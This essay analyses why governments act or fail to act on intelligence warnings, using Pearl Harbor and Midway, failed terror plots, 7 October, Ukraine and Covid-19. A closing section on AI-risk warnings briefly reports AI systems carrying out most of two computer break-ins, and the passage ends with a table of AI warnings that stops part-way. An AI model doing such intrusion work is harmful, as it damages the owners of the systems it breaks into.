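Better research designs can remove part of the problem. *Warning about War* compares how different members of the European Union received warnings of the 2008 war in Georgia. Since the war happened for all of them, hindsight alone cannot explain why some governments were more receptive than others. But this comparison, like the three cases to which Ikani applies the new scale, still begins with an event that took place. To find out how often inaction is a mistake, researchers would have to follow every warning an agency issued over a decade or more, including the forgotten ones. They would also need to record how much harm each mistake did. Otherwise, the Foreign Office researcher, who made two errors in 47 years, would seem to have done very well.

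## Whether more specific warning leads to action

Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares surprise attacks that succeeded with attacks that were prevented. Dahl concludes that governments prevent attacks only when they have precise, tactical intelligence about the plan and their decision-makers are receptive to it. He finds that strategic warning is much less effective. Officials often say they want it, but it is usually too general to give them a sense of urgency.

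If he is right, an agency that wants officials to act on its warnings should try to learn more about particular plots and not expect much from better general warnings.

### Too much noise or too few signals

The older explanation comes from *Pearl Harbor* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at RAND, a US policy institute. She distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the Japanese attack, from noise, the much larger body of evidence that pointed to something else or to nothing. US intelligence could read secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. She argued that it missed the attack because irrelevant material hid the relevant material. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and her husband, summarise her main finding that messages which later seemed unmistakable warnings of an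 air raid on Hawaii were ambiguous in December 1941. Some did not fit such a raid, and good evidence also supported all the wrong interpretations at the time.

Dahl agrees that investigators nearly always find warnings after an attack, but he thinks they are usually the wrong kind. E-International Relations' *On the Role of Intelligence in the Pacific Theater*, which draws on his book, reports that most of the warnings before Pearl Harbor were strategic, although a few concerned hostile action around Hawaii. Dahl thinks nobody had collected the decisive evidence, whereas Wohlstetter thinks the analysts had it but could not pick it out.

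The two explanations call for different reforms. In *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a 2008 Belfer Center policy brief, Dahl argued that the 9/11 Commission had drawn the wrong lessons. In his view, more imagination, better strategic analysis and new organisations would not stop the next attack, because the intelligence needed had probably not been collected yet. It would have to come from informants, tips and surveillance close to home.

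Wohlstetter and Dahl disagree partly about emphasis. A precise report is useful because it stands out from the noise, so Wohlstetter's account also explains why the kind of intelligence Dahl favours works. Some failures fit her account better than his. In 2001, for example, the CIA held cables on two of the future hijackers, but nobody recognised the cables' importance until late August.

### Pearl Harbor and Midway

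Dahl's central comparison is between two battles fought by the US and Japanese navies six months apart. On 27 November 1941 the US Navy warned its commanders that Japan might make a "sudden aggressive move in any direction." According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024), naval analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on Malaya. A year earlier, an admiral in Hawaii had written that Japan would probably begin a war with an air strike on Pearl Harbor, but he gave no date. The most specific warning came about an hour before the attack, when two radar operators reported a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer on duty assumed they were American bombers and told the operators to disregard them.

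After the attack, navy codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort worked harder on the main Japanese naval code. They could read only a small part of what they intercepted, but by the spring of 1942 they were issuing daily assessments of Japanese plans. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) explains that they reconstructed the grid Japan used for its maps of the Pacific and concluded that "AF", the target of a coming operation, was the American base at Midway. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, took steps to confirm this.

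Other navy analysts disagreed with Rochefort's team, so Nimitz had to choose whom to believe. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020) records the argument for preparing. If the fleet got ready for an attack on 3 June and none came, the navy might look silly, but its ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If the attack came and the fleet was not ready, it would be Pearl Harbor again. Nimitz recalled a carrier force from the South Pacific, and crews finished repairing the carrier Yorktown on 30 May. The services flew more aircraft to Midway than its airfield could properly hold. The Japanese had not expected American carriers to be waiting near Midway.

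Nimitz's decision illustrates the cost-loss rule. Because the codebreakers gave him a place and a date, he could respond with a short, concentrated effort, and a false alarm would have wasted fuel and caused him some embarrassment. Dahl stresses that specific warnings create urgency, but they also reduce the resources needed to respond, which may matter as much.

The comparison supports Dahl's theory but cannot separate the effects of specificity and receptivity, because both increased between December and June. Nimitz had better intelligence than his predecessor, and he knew what Japan had just done to the fleet. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) offers another explanation, attributing the outcomes to the influence of two men and emphasising that Nimitz came to trust his intelligence officer's analysis.

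Dahl then tests the theory, less persuasively, on nine shorter cases, from the outbreak of the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Herman Reinhold, reviewing the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, found the treatment cursory and too centred on the United States. For the 1973 war, Dahl examines why American officials failed to foresee the attack, but not whether Israeli leaders were receptive to their own intelligence. He also does not explain what Washington could have done about the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, even with perfect warning. If officials had no useful action to take, the case is weak evidence about whether a more specific warning would have led them to act.

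The longer terrorism cases come closer to a fair test. Before the 1998 embassy bombings, US officials understood al Qaeda's hostility well but had no sufficiently specific warning of the attacks. In 1993, the FBI had an informant inside the group that planned to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels in New York, the plot that later sent the "Blind Sheikh" to prison. Agents arrested the men while they were mixing fuel and fertiliser in steel drums. Months earlier, the same agencies had failed to prevent the first bombing of the World Trade Center. In a policy brief, Dahl attributes the difference to that bombing, which led the police to look for similar groups and senior officials to listen to what the police found.

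### How the authorities stopped 128 plots

The largest body of evidence is a list of failed terrorist plots. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) lists 176 unsuccessful plots or attacks against American targents between 1987 and October 2010, excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, drawn from press reports, government statements and court records. An attack counted as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if it killed none of its intended victims and did no significant damage. Dahl later extended the list to 2012. By 2013 it contained 227 plots, according to a report quoted in *Terrorism Threat Facing United States* on the sceptical blog Frogtown Follies.

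Of the original 176 plots, 15 failed during the attempt and the plotters called off nine. Dahl could not establish why another 24 failed. The authorities stopped the remaining 128, and Dahl recorded what helped them do so. Some plots appear in more than one row of the table.

| What helped to stop the plot | 89 plots in the US | 39 plots overseas |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
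| Intercepted calls, e-mails or online discussions | 11 | 6 |
| Intelligence or operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| A chance encounter with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

Informants, undercover agents or tips helped stop about three-quarters of the domestic plots. The plan to attack Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, is typical. In January 2006 a group of men took a videotape to an electronics shop to have it copied to a DVD. On the tape, an employee saw men chanting and firing what looked like automatic rifles. He was unsure whether it was serious, but called the police the next day after talking to his family. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months, then arrested the men when two of them tried to buy machine guns. The informants could report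 what the plotters were saying, so analysts didn't have to piece the plot together from scattered clues.

The list is good evidence about how police stop plots, but weaker evidence that specific warning leads to action. Police usually have to know who plotters are to arrest them, so almost any plot they stop will involve some specific information. Dahl admits that he selected cases by their outcome. Informants and tips may have been just as common in attacks that succeeded, but the list cannot show how common they were. It also does not show how many tips as alarming as the shop employee's led to nothing.

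The list also leaves out attacks that a strong door or a guard deterred, so it can't show what preparedness achieves. A method that starts from known plots will therefore overstate the value of informants relative to physical security.

Some of the successes are doubtful too. In 2001 an anonymous letter told the FBI that recruiters had come to Lackawanna, near Buffalo, New York, and named eight men who had supposedly attended an al Qaeda camp. The FBI began watching the men as early as June, but its concern grew only after September. In 2002 one of them sent an e-mail from Bahrain about a "very huge" meal, and the FBI arrested six of the group. They had trained with al Qaeda but were not planning any attack. The letter was specific and partly accurate, but officials felt little urgency at first and may have overreacted later.

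### What Israel knew before 7 October 2023

Before the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel had far more detailed information than its foreign partners' general warnings provided. In 2022 its intelligence services obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion from Gaza, which they called "Jericho Wall". Wirtz, an American scholar of intelligence, gives the fullest account of what followed in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (2024). In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of the plan. Soldiers monitoring the border repeatedly reported that Hamas was assessing the fence and rehearsing how to breach it.

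These reports reached many people. Officers in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence branch, had seen the plan and dismissed it 14 months before the attack, according to Copple. Intelligence officers in units along the Gaza border received the analyst's warning in July. Senior military officials heard about unusual activity, but the reports described it as ordinary terrorist activity. It's unclear whether anyone showed the plan to civilian leaders.

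Israeli officials mostly accepted that the reports were accurate but did not believe Hamas could carry out the plan. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence judged that Hamas could breach the barrier in a few places at most. On 7 October, about 4,000 attackers crossed it in roughly 30 places, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages.

Wirtz explains the mistake with the strategist Michael Handel's idea that the riskier an operation looks, the less the intended victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. Israeli analysts were right that Hamas could not defeat an alert Israeli army, but they did not ask what Hamas could do before the army was alert. The units on the border were at half strength because of a Jewish holiday, and the army apparently had no plan for a large surprise attack from Gaza.

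Dahl's theory is consistent with Israel's failure to act on Hamas's plan, because the theory requires receptive officials as well as precise intelligence. In an interview with the *Journal of Intelligence Research and Studies* (2024), he said that Israeli leaders had not believed the plan, and that male superiors seem to have ignored women who were watching the border. But the case undermines his low opinion of strategic warning. In *Early Warning Revisited* (2025), which draws partly on the Israeli army's own inquiries, Shapira, a retired Israeli intelligence colonel, argues that the tactical failure resulted from a strategic one. Israeli leaders thought that earlier fighting had deterred Hamas, that the barrier would stop any raid, and that work permits and money from Qatar gave Hamas something to lose. The plan seemed "imaginary" because it contradicted all three beliefs.

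During 2023 the intelligence services had warned the government that Israel's power to deter its enemies was weakening. They did not apply this warning to Gaza, and the army's head of intelligence research expected an attack from the north. A good strategic warning about Hamas might have made the plan and the border reports look credible. More detail would probably have helped less, since Israel already had information on the attackers, the place and the method.

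Israel didn't know the date of the attack, and it could not have kept thousands of extra troops on the border for 14 months based on an old document. But it could have written a plan for defending the border villages against a mass attack, which would have taken very few resources.

### The warnings about Ukraine

In October 2021, US intelligence officers told the White House that Russia was probably planning a major attack on Ukraine. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021 – Summer 2022* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes how the warning became more detailed. By December, US officials estimated that Russia had deployed 70,000 troops, could deploy up to 175,000, and could attack early in 2022. British officials noticed that important units and large stocks of ammunition had stayed in Belarus after an exercise. Russia was also moving medical supplies, including blood,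 towards the border.

Washington and London shared this intelligence with allies and published an unusual amount of it. In January 2022 the US government accused Russia of recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the government. The British defence ministry tweeted likely routes of attack, which proved correct. The governments that received these warnings responded very differently from one another.

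| Government | What its leaders or services expected | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | A large invasion, with Kyiv a likely target | Published intelligence, sent weapons, prepared sanctions |
| Estonia | Russia ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February | Its foreign intelligence service warned publicly |
| Ukraine | A bluff, or heavier fighting in the eastern Donbas region | Made some preparations, delayed full mobilisation, urged calm |
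| France | An invasion possible but too costly, and likely to wait for better weather | Its military intelligence doubted the warning until the evening before |
| Germany | Moscow deterred by the cost of an invasion | Pursued diplomacy |

Dates were the weakest part of the warnings. Officials suggested that Russia would invade on 20 January, and President Biden told allies that the attack could come on 16 February. It began on 24 February. US officials believed, apparently correctly, that President Putin would not make the final decision until the last minute, and intelligence agencies cannot discover a date that the attacker has not yet chosen. But the missed dates gave sceptics another reason to doubt the warning.

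President Zelensky also had practical reasons to play down the warnings. He told Biden that talk of invasion was causing panic in the markets, at an estimated cost of more than $15 billion, and he later said that people would have fled the country if the government had spread alarm. His commander-in-chief wanted to mobilise faster but met political resistance. Ukrainian officers expected the main attack in the Donbas and thought the Russian forces north of Kyiv were a diversion. As a result, Russia outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1 in the north at the start of the invasion and surprised them at Hostomel airport, outside Kyiv.

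The problem in Berlin was closer to disbelief. For *Caught off guard?*, Michaels (2024) interviewed German officials and outside experts. Some officials had taken the American and British disclosures "with a pinch of salt" because they did not know the sources. The experts found that the government had little interest in discussing a large invasion, although researchers at German universities and think tanks were warning of one publicly, accurately and in good time.

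Accounts conflict on whether the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, expected Russia to invade Ukraine. Its head, Bruno Kahl, later said the service had been confident two weeks beforehand that Russia would invade, but he reportedly told the director of the CIA shortly before the attack that it would not happen. Kahl travelled to Kyiv for talks on 23 February and had to flee by road the next day.

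Gustafson and colleagues regard the case as support for Dahl, because detailed intelligence made American and British officials receptive, but the rest of their evidence counts against him. They concede that the American assessments, though comprehensive, had no immediate effect on allies. The details that persuaded British officials did not persuade German or French officials, so the responses must have differed mainly because of the recipients. However, the governments may not have seen identical evidence, and even a very specific published claim can be hard to check without its source.

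The case also shows that a precise warning to receptive officials may not prevent an attack. Biden believed the warning and still could not deter Putin, but he and his allies gained time to arm Ukraine, prepare sanctions and bring NATO together. They might have used that time better if they had forecast the course of the war as well as they forecast the invasion, since they needed both forecasts to decide what to send. US analysts thought Kyiv could fall within days, and some critics argue that this overestimate of Russian strength delayed and reduced weapons shipments.

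### Waiting for an unambiguous warning

Copple, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, watched a group of US military planners argue for more than 90 minutes over how to define "unambiguous warning". They disagreed more at the end than at the start. The term matters because US planners have commonly expected warning to arrive in three stages. Strategic warning comes first, then ambiguous warning as military preparations become visible, and finally unambiguous warning in the last days before a war. Copple found that many officials assume the last stage will always arrive, with enough time for final preparations, and considers any plan that depends on it a mistake.

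In 1973, Israel wrongly assumed that it would have 48 hours of clear warning before an Egyptian attack, enough time to call up the reserves. Its intelligence officers believed that Egypt would not attack without long-range aircraft and enough Scud missiles, an informal list of conditions known as "the Concept". They watched Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign, but Egypt had decided to start with a ground assault across the Suez Canal.

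Egypt had also held large exercises near the canal every year, so troops moving towards it in October looked normal. Days before the war, Egypt announced that it was sending 20,000 reservists home. On 5 October Israeli commanders realised what was happening, and they ordered a partial call-up the next morning, the day of the attack. They had planned to call up reservists at least two days before a war.

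According to Copple, the two American commanders at Pearl Harbor had enough warning to act but waited for information that would remove the remaining doubt. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling had made a similar point in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He observed that people seldom act decisively until they are certain the crisis has come, and that by then it is usually too late.

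Copple recommends that planners stop requiring certainty and base their measures on ambiguous warning, meaning the adversary's posture and readiness for war. This would lead to more false alarms. An Israeli government that mobilised for every Egyptian exercise would have damaged its economy each autumn and probably stopped mobilising after a few years. The advice makes more sense for measures that are cheap or easy to reverse, such as moving ammunition forward or cancelling leave.

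Copple does not weigh these costs in detail, and both main examples are disasters, so they can't show how often waiting was the right choice. But the criticism of the plans is well supported. Shortly before the 2023 attack, influential Israelis were still defending the arrangement that had failed in 1973. Shapira quotes a 2019 proposal for the country's security doctrine, in which a former chief of staff and others wrote that timely early warning "eliminates the need for constant readiness".

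Dahl's and Copple's conclusions are compatible. If officials usually respond only to precise warnings, as Dahl finds, then waiting for precise evidence is dangerous, because they may never get it. They would do better to decide in advance which measures an ambiguous warning should trigger.

### What strategic warning contributes

Grabo and Davis both argued that strategic warning makes tactical warning more likely. Dahl's cases give this argument considerable support, although he draws a different lesson from them.

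Intelligence collection depends on a prior judgement about where to look. Rochefort's codebreakers redoubled their efforts because the country was at war with Japan, and the FBI searched for extremist groups in 1993 because one of them had just bombed the World Trade Center. Even tips from the public depend on some general sense of danger. The shop employee in New Jersey who saw men shooting and chanting on a tape had to decide whether it meant anything. If Americans had never heard of al Qaeda, he might well have copied the tape and forgotten it.

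A general awareness of danger also prepares people to take specific reports seriously. The letter about Lackawanna became urgent when the FBI's view of the threat changed. At Pearl Harbor, the officer on duty had an innocent explanation for the radar report, and nothing he knew made him question it.

Someone also has to pay for the means to detect and stop an attack. Small Wars Journal's *This Week at War* (2012), a column on military affairs, classes Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 2001 as tactical surprises, because the government had long known about both enemies, and warns agencies against neglecting tactical warning. But according to a reader's comment beneath the column, the navy in Hawaii had less than a fifth of the patrol aircraft and crews it needed to watch the surrounding ocean continuously. If that is right, better tactical warning would have required officials to decide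 on more aircraft well before December 1941, and they would have had only strategic warning to base that decision on.

Proctor likewise holds that an intelligence service needs all four functions of warning to do its job. An agency that did only the urgent, detailed work would soon have little to report in detail.

In these examples, however, it was usually an attack rather than a document that made people receptive. Japan's raid prepared Nimitz for Midway, the first World Trade Center bombing prepared the FBI for the second plot, and the attacks of September 2001 changed how the bureau saw Lackawanna. Dahl could reply that written strategic warnings rarely have this effect, and the summer of 2001 would support him. Norway's law on foreign takeovers is an exception, since lawmakers passed it after a general warning.

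### Specificity and receptivity

Specific warning is not sufficient for action. Israel had the plan of attack, and Ukraine had months of detailed warning from well-informed allies. Whether it is necessary depends on the action. To arrest a group of plotters or ambush a fleet, the authorities need to know roughly who or where they are. They sometimes find out by luck, as in nine of the 128 plots on Dahl's list. One of these was Ressam's in 1999, when a customs agent became suspicious of him at the border. But governments can build defences, write plans and buy equipment without a name or a date. Dahl's theory is about preventing particular attacks, so it does not prove that general warnings cannot justify preparedness.

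Receptivity is the weaker half of the theory because it is easy to infer from whether officials acted, as Nimitz did and the Israeli generals did not. If receptivity is judged that way, the theory cannot be disproved, because any specific warning that officials ignored counts as a case of low receptivity.

In the 2024 interview, Dahl defines receptivity in a way that researchers could apply beforehand, as a close, trusting relationship between leaders who understand what intelligence can do and the officers who advise them. But by that standard, Israel's leaders seem to have been fairly receptive in 2023. Political leaders, commanders and intelligence chiefs agreed that Hamas was deterred. Trust failed lower down, between the people watching the border and the officers above them. Closer relations at the top might only have strengthened the leaders' mistaken belief about Hamas.

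A better test would be whether officials were ready to hear a particular warning, judged by evidence from before the event. Researchers could check whether a government had a plan for the scenario or had ever rehearsed it, and whether officials would discuss it with people who thought it likely. The Israeli army apparently had no plan for a mass attack from Gaza, and experts in Berlin found little interest in discussing a full invasion of Ukraine. An observer could have noticed both beforehand.

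## Pandemic warnings: a known danger with no date

Dahl's theory is about planned attacks that the authorities can stop. A pandemic usually has no planner, so officials don't have to work out an adversary's intentions, and their precautions can't provoke an attack. This removes two common reasons for ignoring a general warning. But some of the most useful measures, such as vaccine research or a testing system that can expand quickly, take years, so governments have to start on them before they know which disease is coming, or when. The American and British governments had both received general warnings of a pandemic for years before Covid-19.

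### The warnings before 2020

In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Baroness Hallett (2024) found that British officials had ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until just before Covid-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day briefing papers put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% in any year, because three had occurred in the twentieth century. They put the number of deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000.

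This was a category-level warning, but unlike the August 2001 brief it included a probability. A yearly chance of 3% is about 26% over ten years but only about 6% over two, so a minister who expected to leave the post soon could assume a successor would probably face the pandemic. Multiplying 3% by 750,000 gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year. That is too high, because 750,000 was a worst case, but even a tenth of that average would justify considerable spending.

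Officials also admitted what they did not know. In the 2014 national risk assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) later published, they wrote that the nature of the virus and its impacts "cannot be known in advance". In another planning document, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), they described Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, as a low risk to the wider country, but accepted that a new airborne disease might spread steadily from person to person.

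US intelligence agencies published their warnings in a yearly assessment of worldwide threats. In 2017 and 2018, analysts named a close relative of the Covid-19 virus and wrote that it had "pandemic potential" if it began to spread efficiently between people, according to *U.S. intel agencies warned of rising risk of outbreak like coronavirus* (Dilanian, 2020). On 29 January 2019, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the world remained vulnerable to a flu pandemic or another large outbreak that could cause "massive rates of death and disability". He expected outbreaks to become more frequent as cities grew, travel expanded and people moved into wild areas.

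In *Statement for the Record*, Coats (2019) did not say how likely a pandemic was or when it might come. He also covered cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, great-power competition and environmental change, and cautioned that the order of the topics did not necessarily reflect their importance. A senator who believed all of this would still not have known which danger to spend money on first. Two officials who had read the 2020 edition told *Time* that it contained similar warnings, but the agencies did not present it to Congress on 12 February as planned.

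Both governments had also rehearsed for a pandemic. *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl, 2020) describes an exercise in which outgoing Obama officials took the incoming Trump team through a simulated global flu pandemic. In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held another exercise, about a new coronavirus. Britain held two in 2016, Alice and Cygnus. According to Ikani, their final reports identified clear gaps, including the country's inability to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic.

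### The first specific warnings

In December 2022 the House Intelligence Committee published a review of what US agencies had reported about the virus. The committee's Democrats conducted the review, and its introduction blames President Trump for ignoring the agencies' alarms. The dates it gives are useful whether or not one accepts that judgement. The table combines those dates with the briefings that Dahl and Dilanian describe.

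| Date | Warning | Time before the US declared an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | An analyst at the National Center for Medical Intelligence logs a public notice of the outbreak and considers whether to update the centre's pandemic warning | 73 days |
| 23 January 2020 | A briefer tells the president about the virus and says it does not appear that deadly | 50 days |
| 24 January | The centre puts the chance of a global pandemic within four months at "roughly even" | 49 days |
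| Early February | Analysts conclude, in an article for the President's Daily Brief, that containment is unlikely | About five weeks |
| 25 February | Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tells reporters that the question is when the virus will spread in the country, not if | 17 days |

The warnings were uneven. At a briefing on 23 January, the president heard reassurance about how deadly the virus was. In a briefing the next day, a small unit in the Defense Department judged that a pandemic was as likely as not. The committee believed that several articles about the virus had appeared in the President's Daily Brief by the end of January, but the executive branch refused to hand them over. On 26 February, the day after Messonnier's briefing, the president said that the risk to Americans was low.

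Secret intelligence added little in these weeks. Fortune (2023) reported that the most useful early warnings came from public reports, diplomatic cables and medical experts. According to CNN (2022), the first valuable secret report on the virus did not circulate until late January, so analysts could not answer many of policymakers' questions. Some journalists reported that US agencies had noticed an outbreak as early as November 2019, but the National Center for Medical Intelligence denied it.

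British authorities classed Covid-19 as a high consequence infectious disease on 16 January, according to *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, a Trust the Evidence commentary critical of Hallett's report. The label applies to dangerous infections that need a specialist response, but these do not necessarily cause pandemics. The worst case for a new disease of this type in the 2019 national risk assessment was 200 deaths. The government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March, nearly ten weeks after the classification.

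### Whether the warnings came too late

Dahl concluded that Covid-19 was an intelligence failure with the same three causes as the one before the September 2001 attacks. Strategic warnings were plentiful but ineffective, specific intelligence came too late, and leaders were unreceptive. In Just Security's *Lessons from COVID-19*, he asked where policymakers could have started, given a list of threats as long as Coats's.

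He developed the argument in a 2023 book. According to Ikani's review of the book, *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure* (2024), he found that the strategic warnings did not even persuade officials to improve disease surveillance or medical intelligence analysis. The tactical warnings arrived too late or lacked the detail officials needed. He also argued that a different president would have done no better without earlier and more specific warning.

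Others think officials had enough specific warning. Dahl cites an April 2020 article in which Gregory Treverton, who co-wrote the Yugoslavia study, and Molly Jahn argued that there had been more tactical warning of the virus than of the September 2001 attacks.

The disagreement is partly about which measures the warning was supposed to prompt. The 24 January assessment was tactical in content, since it covered one virus over four months. It probably came too late to keep the virus out of the United States. The CDC later found that limited community spread had probably begun there in late January or early February, at levels too low for its monitoring to detect. But seven weeks was long enough to order masks and test kits, prepare hospitals and decide who would be in charge, all of which were worth doing at even odds of a pandemic.

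Seven weeks was too short to create a national testing and tracing system from almost nothing. A government that already had a small one could have expanded it in that time. The warning of 24 January was therefore much more useful to a country that had acted on earlier general warnings.

A lack of specific intelligence does not fully explain the president's response either. On 7 February he told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than "even your strenuous flus". He may have learned this from President Xi of China, whom he had spoken to the day before, rather than from his briefers, but he apparently believed it. Dahl judges that the president was much less receptive to warnings than President Bush had been in 2001. But many other governments and US states were also slow to respond, so his attitude cannot be the whole explanation.

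### Ikani's three scales

Ikani's 2025 study grades warnings separately on analysis, communication and political reception, which shows where a warning broke down. Each scale has five grades: full success, near success, "moderate success/failure", significant failure and complete failure. In a near success for political reception, officials broadly understand the warning and have good options, though they may be unsure which to choose. In a significant failure, bias, competing interests or unclear responsibility limits them to modest steps.

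Ikani applied the scales to three cases, using 23 public records and other published material.

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the UK | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, as seen by the EU | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

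In the election case, US agencies correctly attributed the hacking of the Democratic Party's networks in 2015, but the warning took more than a year to reach the party's leaders or senior White House officials. Before the annexation of Crimea, EU diplomats and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers gave warnings, but other Europeans dismissed them as the paranoia of "Russia hawks".

British analysts foresaw a pandemic, but their analysis received a low grade because it relied too heavily on influenza. Communication received the lowest grade because scientists had no structured way to advise ministers, departments did not share essential data, and few people challenged the idea that a managed spread of the virus would produce herd immunity. Ministers worried about the economy and how the public would receive a lockdown. The chief scientific adviser noted that Boris Johnson, the prime minister,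 had talked of letting the virus "rip". Johnson said in 2023 that he should have "twigged" sooner how serious it was.

The three scales are useful because each points to a different remedy. A phone call to the right person might have helped the Democratic Party in 2015, while better analysts would not have. The grade of "complete failure" for British communication is harder to accept. Officials told Hancock about the pandemic risk on his first day, with a probability and a death toll, so the general warning reached the responsible minister quickly and clearly. Most of the evidence for the grade concerns scientific advice and data during the outbreak. It would have been fairer to grade the long-standing warning separately from the warnings of early 2020. The first would probably have rated as a near success in communication, and the second would probably have received a poor grade.

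The scales also measure only how well a warning reaches officials and how they receive it, so they leave out any preparations that follow. A government could score badly in 2020 and still have benefited from preparations it made ten years earlier.

### What general warning bought

Dahl's account of the outbreak includes some successes. ProMED and HealthMap, two services that collect reports of disease from around the world, were among the first in the West to report the new virus. The analyst who logged the first notice on 31 December took it from ProMED. Governments and health organisations had developed or strengthened many such systems after severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), Ebola and other outbreaks, and Dahl thinks the crisis would have been much worse without them. This partial success somewhat weakens the argument that strategic warning achieved almost nothing.

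Vaccine research probably brought the largest benefit. Scientists had worked on coronavirus vaccines since SARS appeared in 2002, and the Oxford group that developed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines had tested a similar one against MERS. Britain had also stockpiled antiviral drugs and protective equipment for a flu pandemic. The drugs did not work against the coronavirus, but hospitals could still use the masks and gloves.

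Other preparations had lapsed or did not work. Funding for PREDICT, a US programme that searched for animal viruses capable of infecting people, ended in September 2019. Canada's automated outbreak-warning network appears to have been inactive in the months before the pandemic. A Senate committee found that CDC surveillance missed at least half of the infections that entered the United States in January and February 2020. According to NACCHO, an association of local health departments, a House subcommittee blamed the country's poor preparation partly on chronic underfunding.

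It is hard to say how much of this progress resulted from warnings. The surveillance systems and vaccine research mostly followed real outbreaks. South Korea, which tested widely in early 2020, had changed its rules for approving test kits after a MERS outbreak in 2015. General warnings may have helped keep such work going between outbreaks, but apparently not reliably.

### The objection that governments prepared for the wrong disease

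Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials took a general warning seriously for 15 years and still prepared for the wrong thing, so such warnings may be a poor guide to action.

The details of the British plans weaken this objection. Officials used one worst-case scenario for influenza and another for all new infectious diseases. In 2019 the influenza scenario assumed 820,000 deaths and the other assumed 200. Officials based the smaller figure on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, although their expert advisers had cautioned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger outbreak.

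Planners also made opposite assumptions about control in the two scenarios. They treated the spread of influenza as more or less unstoppable and prepared to cope with the sick and the dead. For a new disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would end the outbreak. Covid-19 spread on the scale expected of influenza but called for contact tracing, and no plan covered that combination. People without symptoms could also pass it on more often than with influenza, according to Ikani, and no adaptable antiviral drug existed. The government virtually abandoned its 2011 influenza strategy, its only pandemic strategy, as soon as the virus arrived.

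Hallett rejected the claim, made by several witnesses to the inquiry, that nobody could have foreseen such an event, because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the risk assessments, gave a better defence, saying that it was unreasonable to plan for everything and that her unit lacked the staff for many pandemic scenarios. The system relied instead on adapting general capabilities quickly.

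Her approach would have been sound if the capabilities had existed, but Britain had no testing and tracing system it could expand. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) had proposed preparing for the traits that any catastrophic germ would probably share, such as efficient spread between people and a substantial death rate. This would have taken less work than writing a plan for every virus. Planners who started from those traits would have asked how to slow an infection that nobody had yet identified.

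British officials turned a sound general warning into one detailed scenario that proved wrong. The error is stronger evidence against false precision than against general warnings. It also explains only part of the failure, because the 2016 exercises had already found the country unready for a severe pandemic, whichever virus caused it.

The UK government has since adopted broader pandemic scenarios in its risk assessment, and its response to Hallett's report lists a single cabinet committee for resilience and a national programme of exercises. Hallett also wants planners to give likelihood less weight, because officials can rarely estimate it well and unlikely disasters still happen. That is sensible for deciding which dangers to examine, but a minister choosing between a stockpile of masks and a flood barrier is still better off with a rough estimate like Hancock's 3% than with none.

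## General and specific warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026, and what followed them

Officials can estimate the yearly chance of a flu pandemic by counting past ones. Most of the harms people fear from AI have no such record, and for years the warnings about them rested on argument and laboratory tests. Between November 2025 and July 2026, however, AI companies disclosed two computer break-ins in which AI systems did most or all of the work. In the same period Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed that a new model could find serious flaws in almost any important software.

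The table lists four general warnings, followed by these three demonstrated ones. Each delay runs from the day the warning became public.

| Warning | Harm | Actor | Method | Time | Demonstration | Requested action | Official response and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | None | None | None | None | Make the risk a global priority | Companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, 52 days; executive order, 5 months |
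| Amodei's Senate testimony, July 2023 | Biological attacks | Many more people than today | AI help with difficult steps | 2–3 years | Tests, in outline | Safety testing | The same order, 3 months |
| US threat assessment, March 2026 | Several, from warfare to lost economic advantage | Mainly China | Various | Already under way | Past uses of AI | None | No clear response |
| Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | Faster and more complex cyberattacks | None | Quick use of software flaws | Months | None | Five security measures | Canadian appeal, 2 days; US measures had begun earlier |
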